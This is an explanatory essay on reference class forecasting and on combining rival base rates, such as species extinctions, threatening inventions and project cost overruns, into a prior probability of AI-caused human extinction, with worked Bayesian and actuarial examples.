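# Combining rival reference classes into a single prior for AI catastrophe

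## What a reference class is and why AI catastrophe has several

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that they can be used to estimate how likely an outcome is in the new one. A car insurer who wants to know how likely a new customer is to crash this year looks up past customers of the same age with the same sort of car and calculates the share who crashed in a year. That share is the base rate for the class.

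People use the same method when they have far fewer past cases to go on, including to estimate how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. There is no record of such catastrophes, so estimators start from past cases of something else, such as new species that displaced old ones or inventions that looked dangerous. They disagree about which cases to start from, and combining their rival starting points into one probability takes a few statistical concepts and a fair amount of judgment.

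### Priors, odds and one update

A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering the specific evidence about a case, and it often comes from a base rate. Forecasters call an estimate from the record of similar cases the outside view. An estimate from the details and mechanisms of the case itself is the inside view. A couple who ask what share of marriages end in divorce are taking the outside view of their own marriage. If they then consider how they handle money and whether either of their mothers lives nearby, they are taking the inside view.

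Suppose a commuter's train ran late on 20 of the last 100 mornings. The base rate is 20%, and with no other information, 20% is also the commuter's prior for tomorrow. Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, which here is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or one to four.

Overnight it snows. The commuter keeps a diary, and it has snow on 6 of the 20 late mornings (30%) and on 8 of the 80 punctual ones (10%). Snow is therefore three times as probable on a late morning as on a punctual one. That 3 is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. It multiplies the odds:

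$$0.25 \times 3 = 0.75$$

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, which here is 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%. Counting gives the same answer, since the train ran late on 6 of the 14 snowy mornings in the diary.

Working in odds keeps the prior and the evidence as two separate numbers, so a reader can inspect each one. When probabilities are very small, they nearly equal the odds, so a likelihood ratio of 3 turns a chance of one in ten thousand into about three in ten thousand.

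Now suppose tomorrow is a Monday, and the train ran late on 40% of Mondays. The commuter could just as well have started from that rate. The odds would then have been 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. If snow has the same likelihood ratio on Mondays, updating on it raises the odds to 2, which is a probability of 67%. This differs from the earlier 43% only because the commuter counted different mornings.

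### One case, many classes

An aircraft about to take off belongs to the class of all aircraft, the class of its own type, and the class of aircraft that its airline has flown in the past ten years. Each class has its own crash rate, and statisticians and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn explained in the nineteenth century, in *The Logic of Chance*, that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), lives to sixty-one. People with consumption have a much lower survival rate than Englishmen of fifty. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach later gave the problem its name.

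Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, state the condition exactly. Take a case that lies in two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and an outcome F. The problem arises whenever

$$\Pr[F \mid S_1] \neq \Pr[F \mid S_2]$$

where the bar means "given membership in".

The base rates of two reference classes don't determine the probability for a case that belongs to both. Franklin and Sisson (2007), in *Assessment of Strategies for Evaluating Extreme Risks*, give the example of Tex, a Texan philosopher, where 90% of Texans are rich and 10% of philosophers are. If there are 1,000 Texans and 1,000 philosophers, and 50 people are both, the 100 rich philosophers could include all 50 of the Texan ones or none of them, and either would fit the rate for Texans too. The two base rates are therefore compatible with any probability from 0% to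 100% that Tex is rich. A rule that merges them into one figure has to add an assumption about how the two traits interact.

### Whether another account of probability helps

The problem remains even if a probability is not a frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts of probability: the degree to which evidence supports a claim, a person's degree of confidence, and a physical feature of the world, such as a radium atom's chance of decaying. The mathematical axioms do not determine which concept to use. They fix how probabilities combine but, apart from certainties and impossibilities, leave the starting values open.

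In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that changing the interpretation of probability does not get rid of the reference class problem, because every interpretation with enough content to guide anyone has its own version of it. The classical interpretation divides probability equally among the possible outcomes, so its answer depends on how one lists them. A coin has two outcomes if one lists only heads and tails, and three if one also lists landing on its edge. The logical interpretation measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, so somebody has to decide what that evidence should include. "Everything relevant" does not answer the question because, as Hájek remarks in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (2023), it is unclear what counts as relevant until one already has some probabilities. Propensity theories treat probability as the tendency of a physical set-up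 to produce an outcome, so one has to specify the set-up. For John Smith, it could be a man of fifty or a man of fifty with diseased lungs.

That leaves subjectivism, on which a probability is just someone's degree of belief. Its most permissive form requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other. This form avoids the reference class problem because it doesn't require the probability for John Smith to match the frequency in any class. Hájek objects that it does so by giving up any account of why the probability should guide action, and he calls such interpretations "no-theory" theories. If subjectivists also require beliefs to track observed frequencies, they again have to say which frequencies.

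Hájek thinks half of the problem goes away. If all probability is fundamentally conditional (the probability of one thing given another), then "the chance of reaching sixty-one, given an Englishman of fifty" and "the chance of reaching sixty-one, given consumption" are different quantities that can differ without contradiction, and there is no further fact about which is John Smith's real probability. The practical half remains, because John Smith's insurer still has to charge him one premium. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) accepts this argument and, like Hájek, locates the remaining difficulty in working out which objective considerations ought to constrain a person's degree of belief. Someone who describes a probability of AI catastrophe as "only subjective" therefore still has to choose a class, unless they are content for the number to be unconstrained.

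### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's own answer was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sound up to a point, because a narrower class reflects more of what we know about the case. If the airline's record with this type of aircraft covers enough flights, it is a better guide than the record of all aircraft.

Narrowing a reference class leaves less data. Roth and Tolbert discuss an insurer who wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If the insurer counts only past customers identical to Alice in every way, the class is empty. The insurer therefore has to include people who differ from her, and there are many ways to do that, each with its own mortality rate. The rule's requirement of reliability does not determine how far to narrow the class.

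The other trouble is that there may be no single narrowest class. Roth and Tolbert take an example from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid for admission. Ten people in the crowd are Boy Scouts, and 9 of them paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of them paid. Alfred is the only person there who is both. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% going by the crowd, 10% going by the Scouts and 33% going by the Canadians. Reichenbach's rule discards the crowd and then stalls, because neither the Scouts nor the Canadians contain the other group, and the class inside both has one member, Alfred, whose case is the one in question. (A pedantic reader can work out from the head counts that Alfred must have paid, since otherwise there would be eleven payers. The difficulty returns as soon as the rates are estimates from samples.)

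The problem does shrink in one setting. Roth and Tolbert consider two statistical models that each predict hospital readmission for thousands of patients. If the models' predictions often differ, an analyst can take the patients to whom the first model gives a much higher probability than the second, and check how many were readmitted. The models' average predictions for that group differ, so at least one model is wrong about it. The analyst corrects that model and repeats the comparison. Once the check finds no more errors in either model, their predictions can differ substantially for only a small share of the patients. But the method needs many cases with known outcomes, and Roth and Tolbert are explicit that it does not help with a prediction about a single individual.

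### Why AI catastrophe is a hard instance

The narrowest reference class for the arrival of AI more capable than people is past arrivals of such AI. This class has no members, so its base rate is undefined (zero divided by zero). A class with many members in which the outcome never occurred would be more informative. A thousand flights without a crash, for example, are evidence that crashes are rare.

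When an event has no precedent, people usually widen the reference class until it has members. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has defended this even for events that look unique. No country had left the euro when people began to ask whether Greece would, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that even the strangest geopolitical events are far less unique than extinction from AI, and they point to the classes people have had to fall back on, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. They are right that the cases differ this much, because a Greek exit would actually have been a withdrawal from an agreement, while human extinction caused by AI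 would resemble the loss of the mammoths only in some respects. Much of the argument is about which respects matter.

So every class here is a stand-in, and the stand-ins give very different rates. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) lists classes whose average rates over fifty years range from 0.0054% to 6.69%, a factor of more than 1,200.

Experience cannot do much to narrow the gap either, because nobody has watched a series of AI arrivals turn out well or badly. Franklin and Sisson think people are often better than formal methods at judging which class matters, because over a long time they learn which traits go with which outcomes. This seems true of bank balances, where someone who has known plenty of Texans and plenty of philosophers has some feel for whether being a Texan or a philosopher better predicts a person's balance. For AI, any sense of which class is most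 relevant has to come from theory about how the harm would happen, and people hold different theories.

In practice, most people take their starting prior from the one class that seems natural to them, without surveying the others. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two of these default priors among forecasters who disagreed about the danger. One is that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely from the outset. The other is that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Forecasters call it reference class tennis when each side responds to the other only by citing its own class.

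### The order of the work

The alternative to tennis is to put all the serious candidates on the table and combine them openly. The steps go in this order:

1. Fix the outcome, and the period within which it has to happen. Base rates are very sensitive to this. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed 1% of the world's population within a decade, which is about 2% a year. Raise the bar to 10% of the population and the rate falls to 0.2%.
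2. Collect the classes, including the ones whose answer looks absurd, and work out a base rate for each on the same outcome and the same period.
3. Weight each class by how closely its cases resemble the arrival of advanced AI in the respects that would bring the outcome about. It is best to do this before looking hard at the rates, since it is easy to find reasons for trusting a class whose number one likes.
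4. Pool the weighted rates into one probability. There are several ways to take an average, and with rates this far apart they give very different results.
5. Test the result. Take a class out, or halve its weight, and see whether the number collapses.
6. Update the pooled prior on the evidence about AI itself, by multiplying its odds as the commuter did with the snow. Anything that already went into the weights should not count a second time here.
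7. Report the answer in a form that lets a reader see which of the earlier choices it depends on.

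## How reference class forecasting works in project planning

People who plan railways and roads use a formal version of the outside view called reference class forecasting. They look up how far similar projects went over budget and raise their own estimate accordingly. British transport planners have had to do this for large projects since the early 2000s. The method needs the final costs of past projects, which are available because most projects eventually finish and someone records what they cost.

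Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells how a team that included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how many months the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He said about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and hardly anyone used the curriculum. The expert had known the record of similar teams when he wrote down his own estimate, but had ignored it.

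### Correcting an intuitive estimate

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) proposes a five-step procedure for using that kind of knowledge, illustrated with the sales of a book. Kahneman and Tversky wrote the paper for the US military's research agency and published it in 1979.

The first step is to choose a reference class. A publisher could compare a new novel with the author's earlier books, with books on the same topic, or with hardback novels in general. Hardback novels in general give the best statistics, but they include very different books. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but there may be few of them, and the new one could sell far more or less than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that books on the same topic may be the best compromise.

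Next, the publisher finds the distribution of sales in that class, meaning the average and how widely sales vary around it. Say the average is 4,000 copies. Third, an editor reads the manuscript, loves it, and guesses that it will sell 12,000. People tend to match their predictions to their impressions, so an editor who likes a manuscript more than 95% of those she has read will predict sales in the top 5%. That would be reasonable only if her impressions predicted sales perfectly.

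The fourth step is therefore to judge how well such guesses predict outcomes, using the correlation ρ between past guesses and past sales. It is 0 if the guesses are useless and 1 if they are perfect. If nobody kept records, the editor can estimate how often she would correctly pick the better seller of two novels. If she would be right 80% of the time, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 is a rough substitute for ρ. Random guesses would be right half the time, which gives 0. Her success rate is easy to overestimate, since people remember the hits they spotted.

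The last step moves the guess x towards the class average m:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = m + \rho\,(x - m)$$

For the novel, the estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If ρ were 0, the estimate would be 4,000 no matter how good the manuscript was.

The editor is probably also too sure of her own judgment. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one book is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class, where ρ is the correlation between her predictions and the actual results. If ρ is 0.6, this factor is 0.8, so her judgment narrows the range by only a fifth.

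Kahneman and Tversky agree that this procedure will almost never predict a runaway bestseller, as an editor might complain. But they argue that a fallible editor who tries to spot bestsellers will also pick out many ordinary books, which is usually a worse mistake than missing a bestseller. They also say that nobody had systematically tested the procedure when they wrote.

### Uplifts for cost overruns

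Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, adapted the idea to construction. Costs had exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over 70 years of data. Working with percentage overruns, as Kahneman and Tversky had suggested, helps because a tram line and a metro have very different costs, but their planners may be over-optimistic to a similar degree.

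Flyvbjerg describes three steps. The planner picks a class of past projects, works out the distribution of their overruns, and places the new project in that distribution. The class must be broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. There is no separate step for judging how reliable the planner's intuition is. According to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), the method assumes that a project will do no better or worse than similar ones have done. This is like setting ρ to 0 for the overrun while keeping the planner's own estimate of the basic cost.

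The planner then adds an uplift, a percentage that depends on how much risk of an overrun the funder will accept. Let C be the base cost, a the acceptable chance of an overrun, and F(u) the share of past projects whose overrun was at most u. The budget B is

$$B = C\,(1+u), \quad \text{where } F(u) = 1 - a$$

So a funder who accepts a 10% chance of an overrun takes the uplift that would have been enough for 90% of past projects.

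The Edinburgh tram was an early case. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives its base cost as £255 million, to which the promoters had added 25% for contingencies and optimism. The reference class was 46 comparable rail projects. For rail, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives an uplift of 40% for an even chance of an overrun and 68% for a 10% chance. In 2020 the consultancy Oxford Global Projects recalculated the uplifts from 355 rail projects, in the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). Applied to the Edinburgh base cost, they give these budgets:

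| Source of the uplift | Accepted chance of overrun | Uplift | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters' own allowance | not stated | 25% | £319m |
| 46 rail projects (2004) | 50% | 40% | £357m |
| 46 rail projects (2004) | 20% | 57% | £400m |
| 46 rail projects (2004) | 10% | 68% | £428m |
| 355 rail projects (2020) | 50% | 19% | £303m |
| 355 rail projects (2020) | 20% | 60% | £408m |

The promoters' allowance was too small to give the tram an even chance of staying within budget under the 2004 figures, but more than enough under the 2020 figures. The result for the same tram changed because adding more projects to the class cut the median by more than half, though it hardly moved the 20% figure.

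The tram opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £776 million. That is about £628 million in 2004 prices, or 146% above the base, and no budget in the table would have covered it. One bad overrun doesn't refute the method, since some are expected. The project was also at an earlier stage than the 2004 uplifts were meant for, and in the 2020 data early estimates carry more risk of a very large overrun. For a rail project at the first business case, the uplift for a 20% chance of an overrun is 121%, which would still have given a budget of only £564 million.

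### How accurate it has been

As late as 2010, Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic, in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, found little evidence on how reference class forecasting compared with its rivals, but there is more now. One good way to test the method is to hold back some finished projects and forecast them. Bayram and Al-Jibouri did this with 420 completed buildings in Turkey, using the overruns of 75% of them to forecast the final costs of the rest. According to the UK government review, the forecasts were better overall than conventional ones, though the size of the improvement depended on how error was measured. The method did best before the buildings had been designed, and simple regression did better once detailed designs existed.

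Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared reference class forecasting with two common alternatives: Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random combinations of costs and delays, and earned value management, which extrapolates from the work and spending so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time. They also tested four reference classes, from construction projects in general to a much more specific group. Cost forecasts from the most specific class missed by the smallest percentage on average.

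It is unclear how reliable this result is. The UK review describes a test on 56 construction projects, while *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes one that used data from a single project. If the second description is right, the method did better on only one project. *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts* (Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam) found, using 52 projects, that matching on more properties improved accuracy but left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable.

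Evidence from national programmes is harder to interpret. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 107 projects in Britain, which had adopted the method, and the United States, which had not. The British forecasts were more accurate than American ones made with Monte Carlo simulation. But the two countries differ in many other ways that affect railway costs, so the method may explain only part of the difference. In Hong Kong, Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok compared the overruns of 25 roadworks projects with those of 863 similar projects. This helps to establish the right uplift, but it does not test whether budgets that included the uplift were sufficient.

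Some studies of reference class forecasting have had unfavourable results. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, followed the budgeting of one large Danish project and concluded that the method did not make its estimates more accurate. He argues that biases are built into the process of estimation, so trying to remove them entirely is futile. Jenkins and colleagues examined 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank and found that the method would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones, and would not have improved the economic performance of the whole set.

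Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found mixed but generally positive results, though most of the favourable comparisons covered few projects or a narrow type of project. The UK review is more positive, but its consultants also maintain the database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's, so they are hardly neutral. The method probably improves early cost estimates for large, fairly standard projects, but the evidence for using it elsewhere is much weaker.

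### Who chooses the class

Planners who choose the reference class can influence the forecast. Cantarelli and colleagues accept that the choice takes judgement, and they call for research on how much forecasts vary when different managers make it. They also report that planners can get round the method without changing the class, by submitting a lower first estimate knowing that an uplift will be added.

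Flyvbjerg says a class must have credible data on enough projects to support statistical conclusions, and the new project must be comparable with them. The 2020 update tries to make this judgment less subjective. Its analysts compared two groups of projects by calculating a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were alike. Overruns on bridges and tunnels did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), so the analysts kept them in one class.

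Choosing a class still takes judgement after the tests are run. When the analysts compared the cost of British roads with roads elsewhere, one test showed no significant difference (p = 0.08) but three others showed a clear one, and they recommended a separate British class. They had only six British bridge and tunnel projects, with a median overrun of 51% against 20% worldwide. The test again showed no significant difference (p = 0.09), and they recommended the worldwide class. A test on six projects can easily miss a real difference, but six projects are also a poor basis for an uplift, and the analysts consider any sample under 20 too small.

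After choosing a class, a planner can also argue for a lower uplift on the grounds that this project is safer than the others. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) allows such adjustments but warns that, without objective evidence, they may reintroduce optimism. The Hong Kong report also calls for strong evidence. These rules limit the planner's discretion reasonably well when there are hundreds of finished projects to check against.

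### Whether the method transfers to AI catastrophe

Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any on record, and that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. He doesn't think this matters for most projects. A city's first metro, for example, is new to the city but uses well-known technology. Both problems apply to forecasting an AI catastrophe, so each condition the method relies on is worth checking separately.

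Reference class forecasting needs many completed cases, and advanced AI has none. The closest parallel in project planning is fusion power. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan propose estimating the cost from other projects of similar novelty and complexity. The reference classes people use for AI are similar stand-ins. Unlike an AI catastrophe, however, a fusion plant will have a budget and a final bill, as a bridge does.

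Reference class forecasting needs an outcome that can be measured the same way in every case. Transport analysts put the actual and estimated costs at the same price level, divide the first by the second and subtract one, which lets them compare a road with a railway. The reference classes used for AI catastrophe record quite different events, such as the extinction of a group of animals or a defect in a product, and somebody has to decide how each corresponds to a human catastrophe. Outcomes are therefore comparable within some of the classes, but not across them. An AI catastrophe is also an extreme outcome, and Kahneman and Tversky warn that sparse data cannot give reliable estimates of extremes.

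Reference class forecasting also requires a known direction of bias. Flyvbjerg's rail uplifts raise the budget because past estimates were usually too low. Even in construction, people dispute the reason. Love and colleagues blame complexity and honest error more than optimism, and some studies have found that estimators were too pessimistic. For AI catastrophe, there is no record of estimates and outcomes. A researcher who spends all day on detailed takeover scenarios might overestimate the danger, and an engineer whose salary depends on building the systems might underestimate it. Without a record, nobody can say whether to raise or lower the usual estimate, so this condition fails as well.

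**Feedback on errors.** Weather forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature contained the true value about as often as they were supposed to, which Kahneman and Tversky attribute to repetition and prompt feedback. Transport planners wait years for feedback, but they do get it. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% a year and someone who puts it at 0.01% both expect next year to pass without one, so neither learns much when it does. They can get feedback on shorter-range questions, but little on the catastrophe itself.

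Without a record of guesses and outcomes there is also no way to measure ρ, the number that determines how far a guess should move towards the class average. Suppose someone's intuitive probability of an AI catastrophe within fifty years is 10%. The procedure was meant for quantities like book sales, so applying it to a probability is a stretch, but the example shows what depends on ρ. Take the highest and lowest rates on Freitas-Groff's list, 6.69% and 0.0054%, as the class averages. If ρ is 0, the corrected probability equals the class average, so it is either 6.69% or 0.0054%. If ρ is 0.2, the two answers are 7.4% and 2.0%. How much the choice of class matters therefore depends on ρ, which nobody can measure, and the choice matters more the less someone trusts intuition about AI.

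### One class at a time

Project planners normally end up with one reference class. Kahneman and Tversky expected several classes to fit most problems, and told the forecaster to choose among them. The UK analysts can merge bridges with tunnels, but only by pooling all the projects into one larger class. Pooling the classes for AI would make little sense, because the combined rate for a list of extinct mammals and defective products would depend mostly on how many of each happened to be included.

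Some newer versions of reference class forecasting combine several sources of information. Kim and Reinschmidt merge a planner's own estimate with the record of a reference class and data on the project's progress. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer give more weight to the most similar cases within a class. But project planning has no standard rule for merging rival classes whose base rates differ.

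## Defining the outcome and collecting the candidate classes

Rates from several reference classes can be combined only if they are probabilities of the same outcome, over the same period and under the same conditions. Published estimates of the danger from AI differ in all these respects, though people often quote them side by side. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three AI researchers' figures, one of which is second-hand. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the wording of a question that 1,321 AI researchers answered in a 2023 survey. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the average from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports on a tournament that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with top records on short-range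 questions.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | extinction | ten years | none stated | over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | extinction | none stated | none stated | about 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none stated | none stated | 5% (median) |
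| Metaculus users | extinction or near-extinction from AI | 2100 | none stated | about 3% |
| AI experts in the tournament | extinction from AI | 2100 | none stated | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | extinction from AI | 2100 | none stated | 0.38% |

We can't tell from these figures whether Irving is more worried than Williams. If Williams thought there was a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate for the three years would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. That is below Irving's estimate, but Irving may have had a much longer period in mind.

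### What the question has to specify

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of catastrophe. In extinction, no living humans remain. In irreversible collapse, people survive but can never again sustain a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost their influence over the future for good. Disempowerment could happen gradually as people hand over more and more decisions, so a total that includes only disaster scenarios will be too low.

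Past cases are better evidence about extinction than about these other outcomes. We know that mammoths are extinct, but a society that collapsed 200 years ago might still recover. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that a loss is permanent.

Mass death is easier to count, but it provides little evidence about extinction because most people survived the disasters on record. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* compiles a record in which disasters ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common. Extending that pattern to the death of everyone would give 0.02% a year, or about 1% over fifty years, but this is a guess because nothing since 1500 has come close to killing everyone. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* describes an earlier analysis that fitted 111 types of statistical distribution to war deaths and extrapolated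 to astronomically low yearly probabilities of extinction.

These outcomes are easy to mix up. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate as a one in six chance of human extinction by 2100. Ord's estimate covered roughly the next hundred years and was for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes that people survive.

The deadline matters too. If the risk is the same every year, a probability p over T years can be converted to fifty years:

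$$p_{50} = 1 - (1 - p)^{50/T}$$

If the annual risk is constant, a 10% risk over ten years becomes 41% over fifty. That assumption is reasonable for asteroids, but the danger from AI could be concentrated in the first few years after someone builds a sufficiently capable system. In that case, the ten-year and fifty-year figures would be nearly the same.

The estimate also depends on whether it assumes that superhuman AI gets built. The record of new species, for example, gives a probability of extinction once a new species has arrived. If that probability is 6.69% and superhuman AI has a 60% chance of arriving within the forecast period, the overall probability is about 4%.

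Zach Freitas-Groff, whose list of rates supplied the extremes quoted earlier, is not entirely clear about which period his rates cover. He summarises his results as priors for extinction by 2070, but describes his fifty-year rates as covering the first fifty years of superhuman AI. The two periods match only if superhuman AI arrived in about 2020.

Finally, a rate can be measured per event or per period. One of Freitas-Groff's sources implies that a biological attack in wartime has a 0.0087% chance of killing everyone. He counts six such attacks in 200 years, so the yearly risk is 0.0087% × 6/200, or about 0.00026%, and the fifty-year risk is about 0.013%. For known extinction threats as a group, his average is 0.12% per event but 0.0054% over fifty years. He suggests favouring the per-event figure if one thinks most of the danger from AI comes early.

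The five-class example uses one definition throughout: human extinction caused by superhuman AI within fifty years of its arrival, given that it arrives. Some of the available rates don't fit this definition well.

### The fullest list of classes

Freitas-Groff published his inventory in May 2023. He calls it rough and non-academic, and he knew of no earlier attempt to collect reference classes for this risk. Five of its six classes give a rate for extinction: new intelligent species, threatening inventions, known extinction threats, current AI systems and product defects.

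The sixth class is governments and corporations, on the theory that a large organisation is a kind of superhuman intelligence made of people. This class has no extinction rate. Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of minority languages and of self-employment, but decided that these were mostly cases of absorption. He instead measures the share of resources that organisations control, which averages 20% in his summary.

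He uses this class and similar measures from three of the others to estimate the share of resources otherwise available to people that a superhuman AI would control. His range is 5% to 60%. For extinction, his range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with an average of about 4% or 0.03% depending on the kind of average. AI control of resources is not necessarily bad, since people might still direct the AI, so he expects the probability of existential catastrophe to fall between the two ranges. Someone who counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe should therefore start from a higher prior than the extinction rates suggest.

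### How many intelligent species to count

The species class covers what happens to other animals when a much more intelligent species appears. Freitas-Groff includes it partly because people often make the comparison. He also argues that most arguments about dangerous AI are about intelligence in general. For example, if capable agents tend to seek resources whatever their goals, capable animals should too. One objection is that humans wiped out other animals in ways that may have no equivalent for AI, such as overhunting. He replies that overhunting is one instance of a species expanding without regard for its neighbours, and that AI could do the same by other means.

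The largest number in this class comes from the extinctions that followed the spread of humans around the world, when 67% of the genera of large animals disappeared. (A genus is a group of closely related species.) But this is the record of a single newcomer. Gorillas are intelligent as well, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by any great ape other than humans. He therefore also divides the human figure by the number of intelligent newcomers. There are four living genera of great apes, including our own, and 72 genera of primates:

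$$\frac{67\%}{4} \approx 16.8\% \qquad\qquad \frac{67\%}{72} \approx 0.93\%$$

The top of his overall range, 1 in 6, is almost exactly the great-ape figure.

The same extinctions can therefore support a rate of 67%, 16.8% or 0.93%. Dividing by 72 treats superhuman AI as a randomly chosen primate, which could be a lemur. This seems hard to defend, because people who worry about AI imagine something that outclasses humans as thoroughly as humans outclassed mammoths. Freitas-Groff accepts that some primates are much less intelligent than the class requires, but thinks clever animals outside the group, such as marine mammals, roughly offset them.

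Not dividing at all has the opposite problem. It leaves a class with one member, and one case cannot show whether humans were typical of very intelligent newcomers or unusually destructive. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that humans may be a special case, but also that they are probably the most intelligent case, which could make the human record the most relevant part of the class.

The rate also depends on which victims one counts. After humans spread, 67% of large-animal genera died out, but 50% of large-animal species and 34% of large and medium-sized mammal species did. Using any of these figures as a probability of human extinction treats humanity as a typical member of the group. Losses were highest in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly and 62% to 80% of large animals died out, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia.

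Most of these extinctions took far longer than fifty years. To get a fifty-year rate, Freitas-Groff assumes that an AI's effects might depend on how much computation it has done. He estimates that fifty years would be enough for superhuman AI to match all the thinking that humans had done by the time the large animals died out. He also gives some weight to the possibility that AI's effects would unfold at the pace of a new biological species, which would have caused almost no extinctions after fifty years. The average falls from 8.91% over the newcomer's lifetime to 6.69% over fifty years. Without the comparison based on computation, the fifty-year rate would be close to zero.

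### Estimating a rate from a clean record

No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed base rate for threatening inventions is zero. But a short record without an extinction does not show that the risk is zero.

The usual solution is to start with a distribution over possible rates and update it on the record. Freitas-Groff uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary case to the record and counting it as half a catastrophe. If n past inventions looked threatening and k of them caused extinction, the estimate for the next one is

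$$\frac{k + 0.5}{n + 1}, \quad \text{which is } \frac{0.5}{n+1} \text{ when } k = 0$$

Laplace's rule of succession, an older alternative, starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases, one of them a catastrophe, so the estimate after n cases without a catastrophe is 1/(n + 2).

To find n, Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could imagine a story leading to something like extinction. Working back from his fifty-year rates, he had about 81 individual inventions, which he grouped into nine categories. He also made a separate estimate by assuming that past technologies looked threatening as often as emerging ones do now, and this gave about seven. The last column below gives the rate at which a record this clean would have had only a 1% chance of occurring, assuming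 the cases were independent:

| Past threats counted | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Laplace's rule | Rate that gives a clean record a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.25% | 11.1% | 48% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

Switching between the two formulas changes the answer by less than a factor of two. Counting 81 threats instead of seven changes it by a factor of about ten, so the result depends mostly on a judgment about what would have looked dangerous at the time.

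The figures for the 9 categories and the 81 inventions are roughly consistent. Each category contains nine inventions on average, and nine inventions with a 0.61% risk each have a combined risk of about 5.4%, close to the 5.0% for a category. The lower rate is appropriate if superhuman AI is a single invention. But given how many companies build AI, it seems more realistic to expect many different systems, each with its own chance of going wrong, and to use a rate closer to the one for a category.

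A clean record of seven or nine cases is weak evidence. It is too short to rule out even a 40% risk with confidence, as the last column of the table shows. With no past cases, both formulas give 50%, which reflects only the starting assumption.

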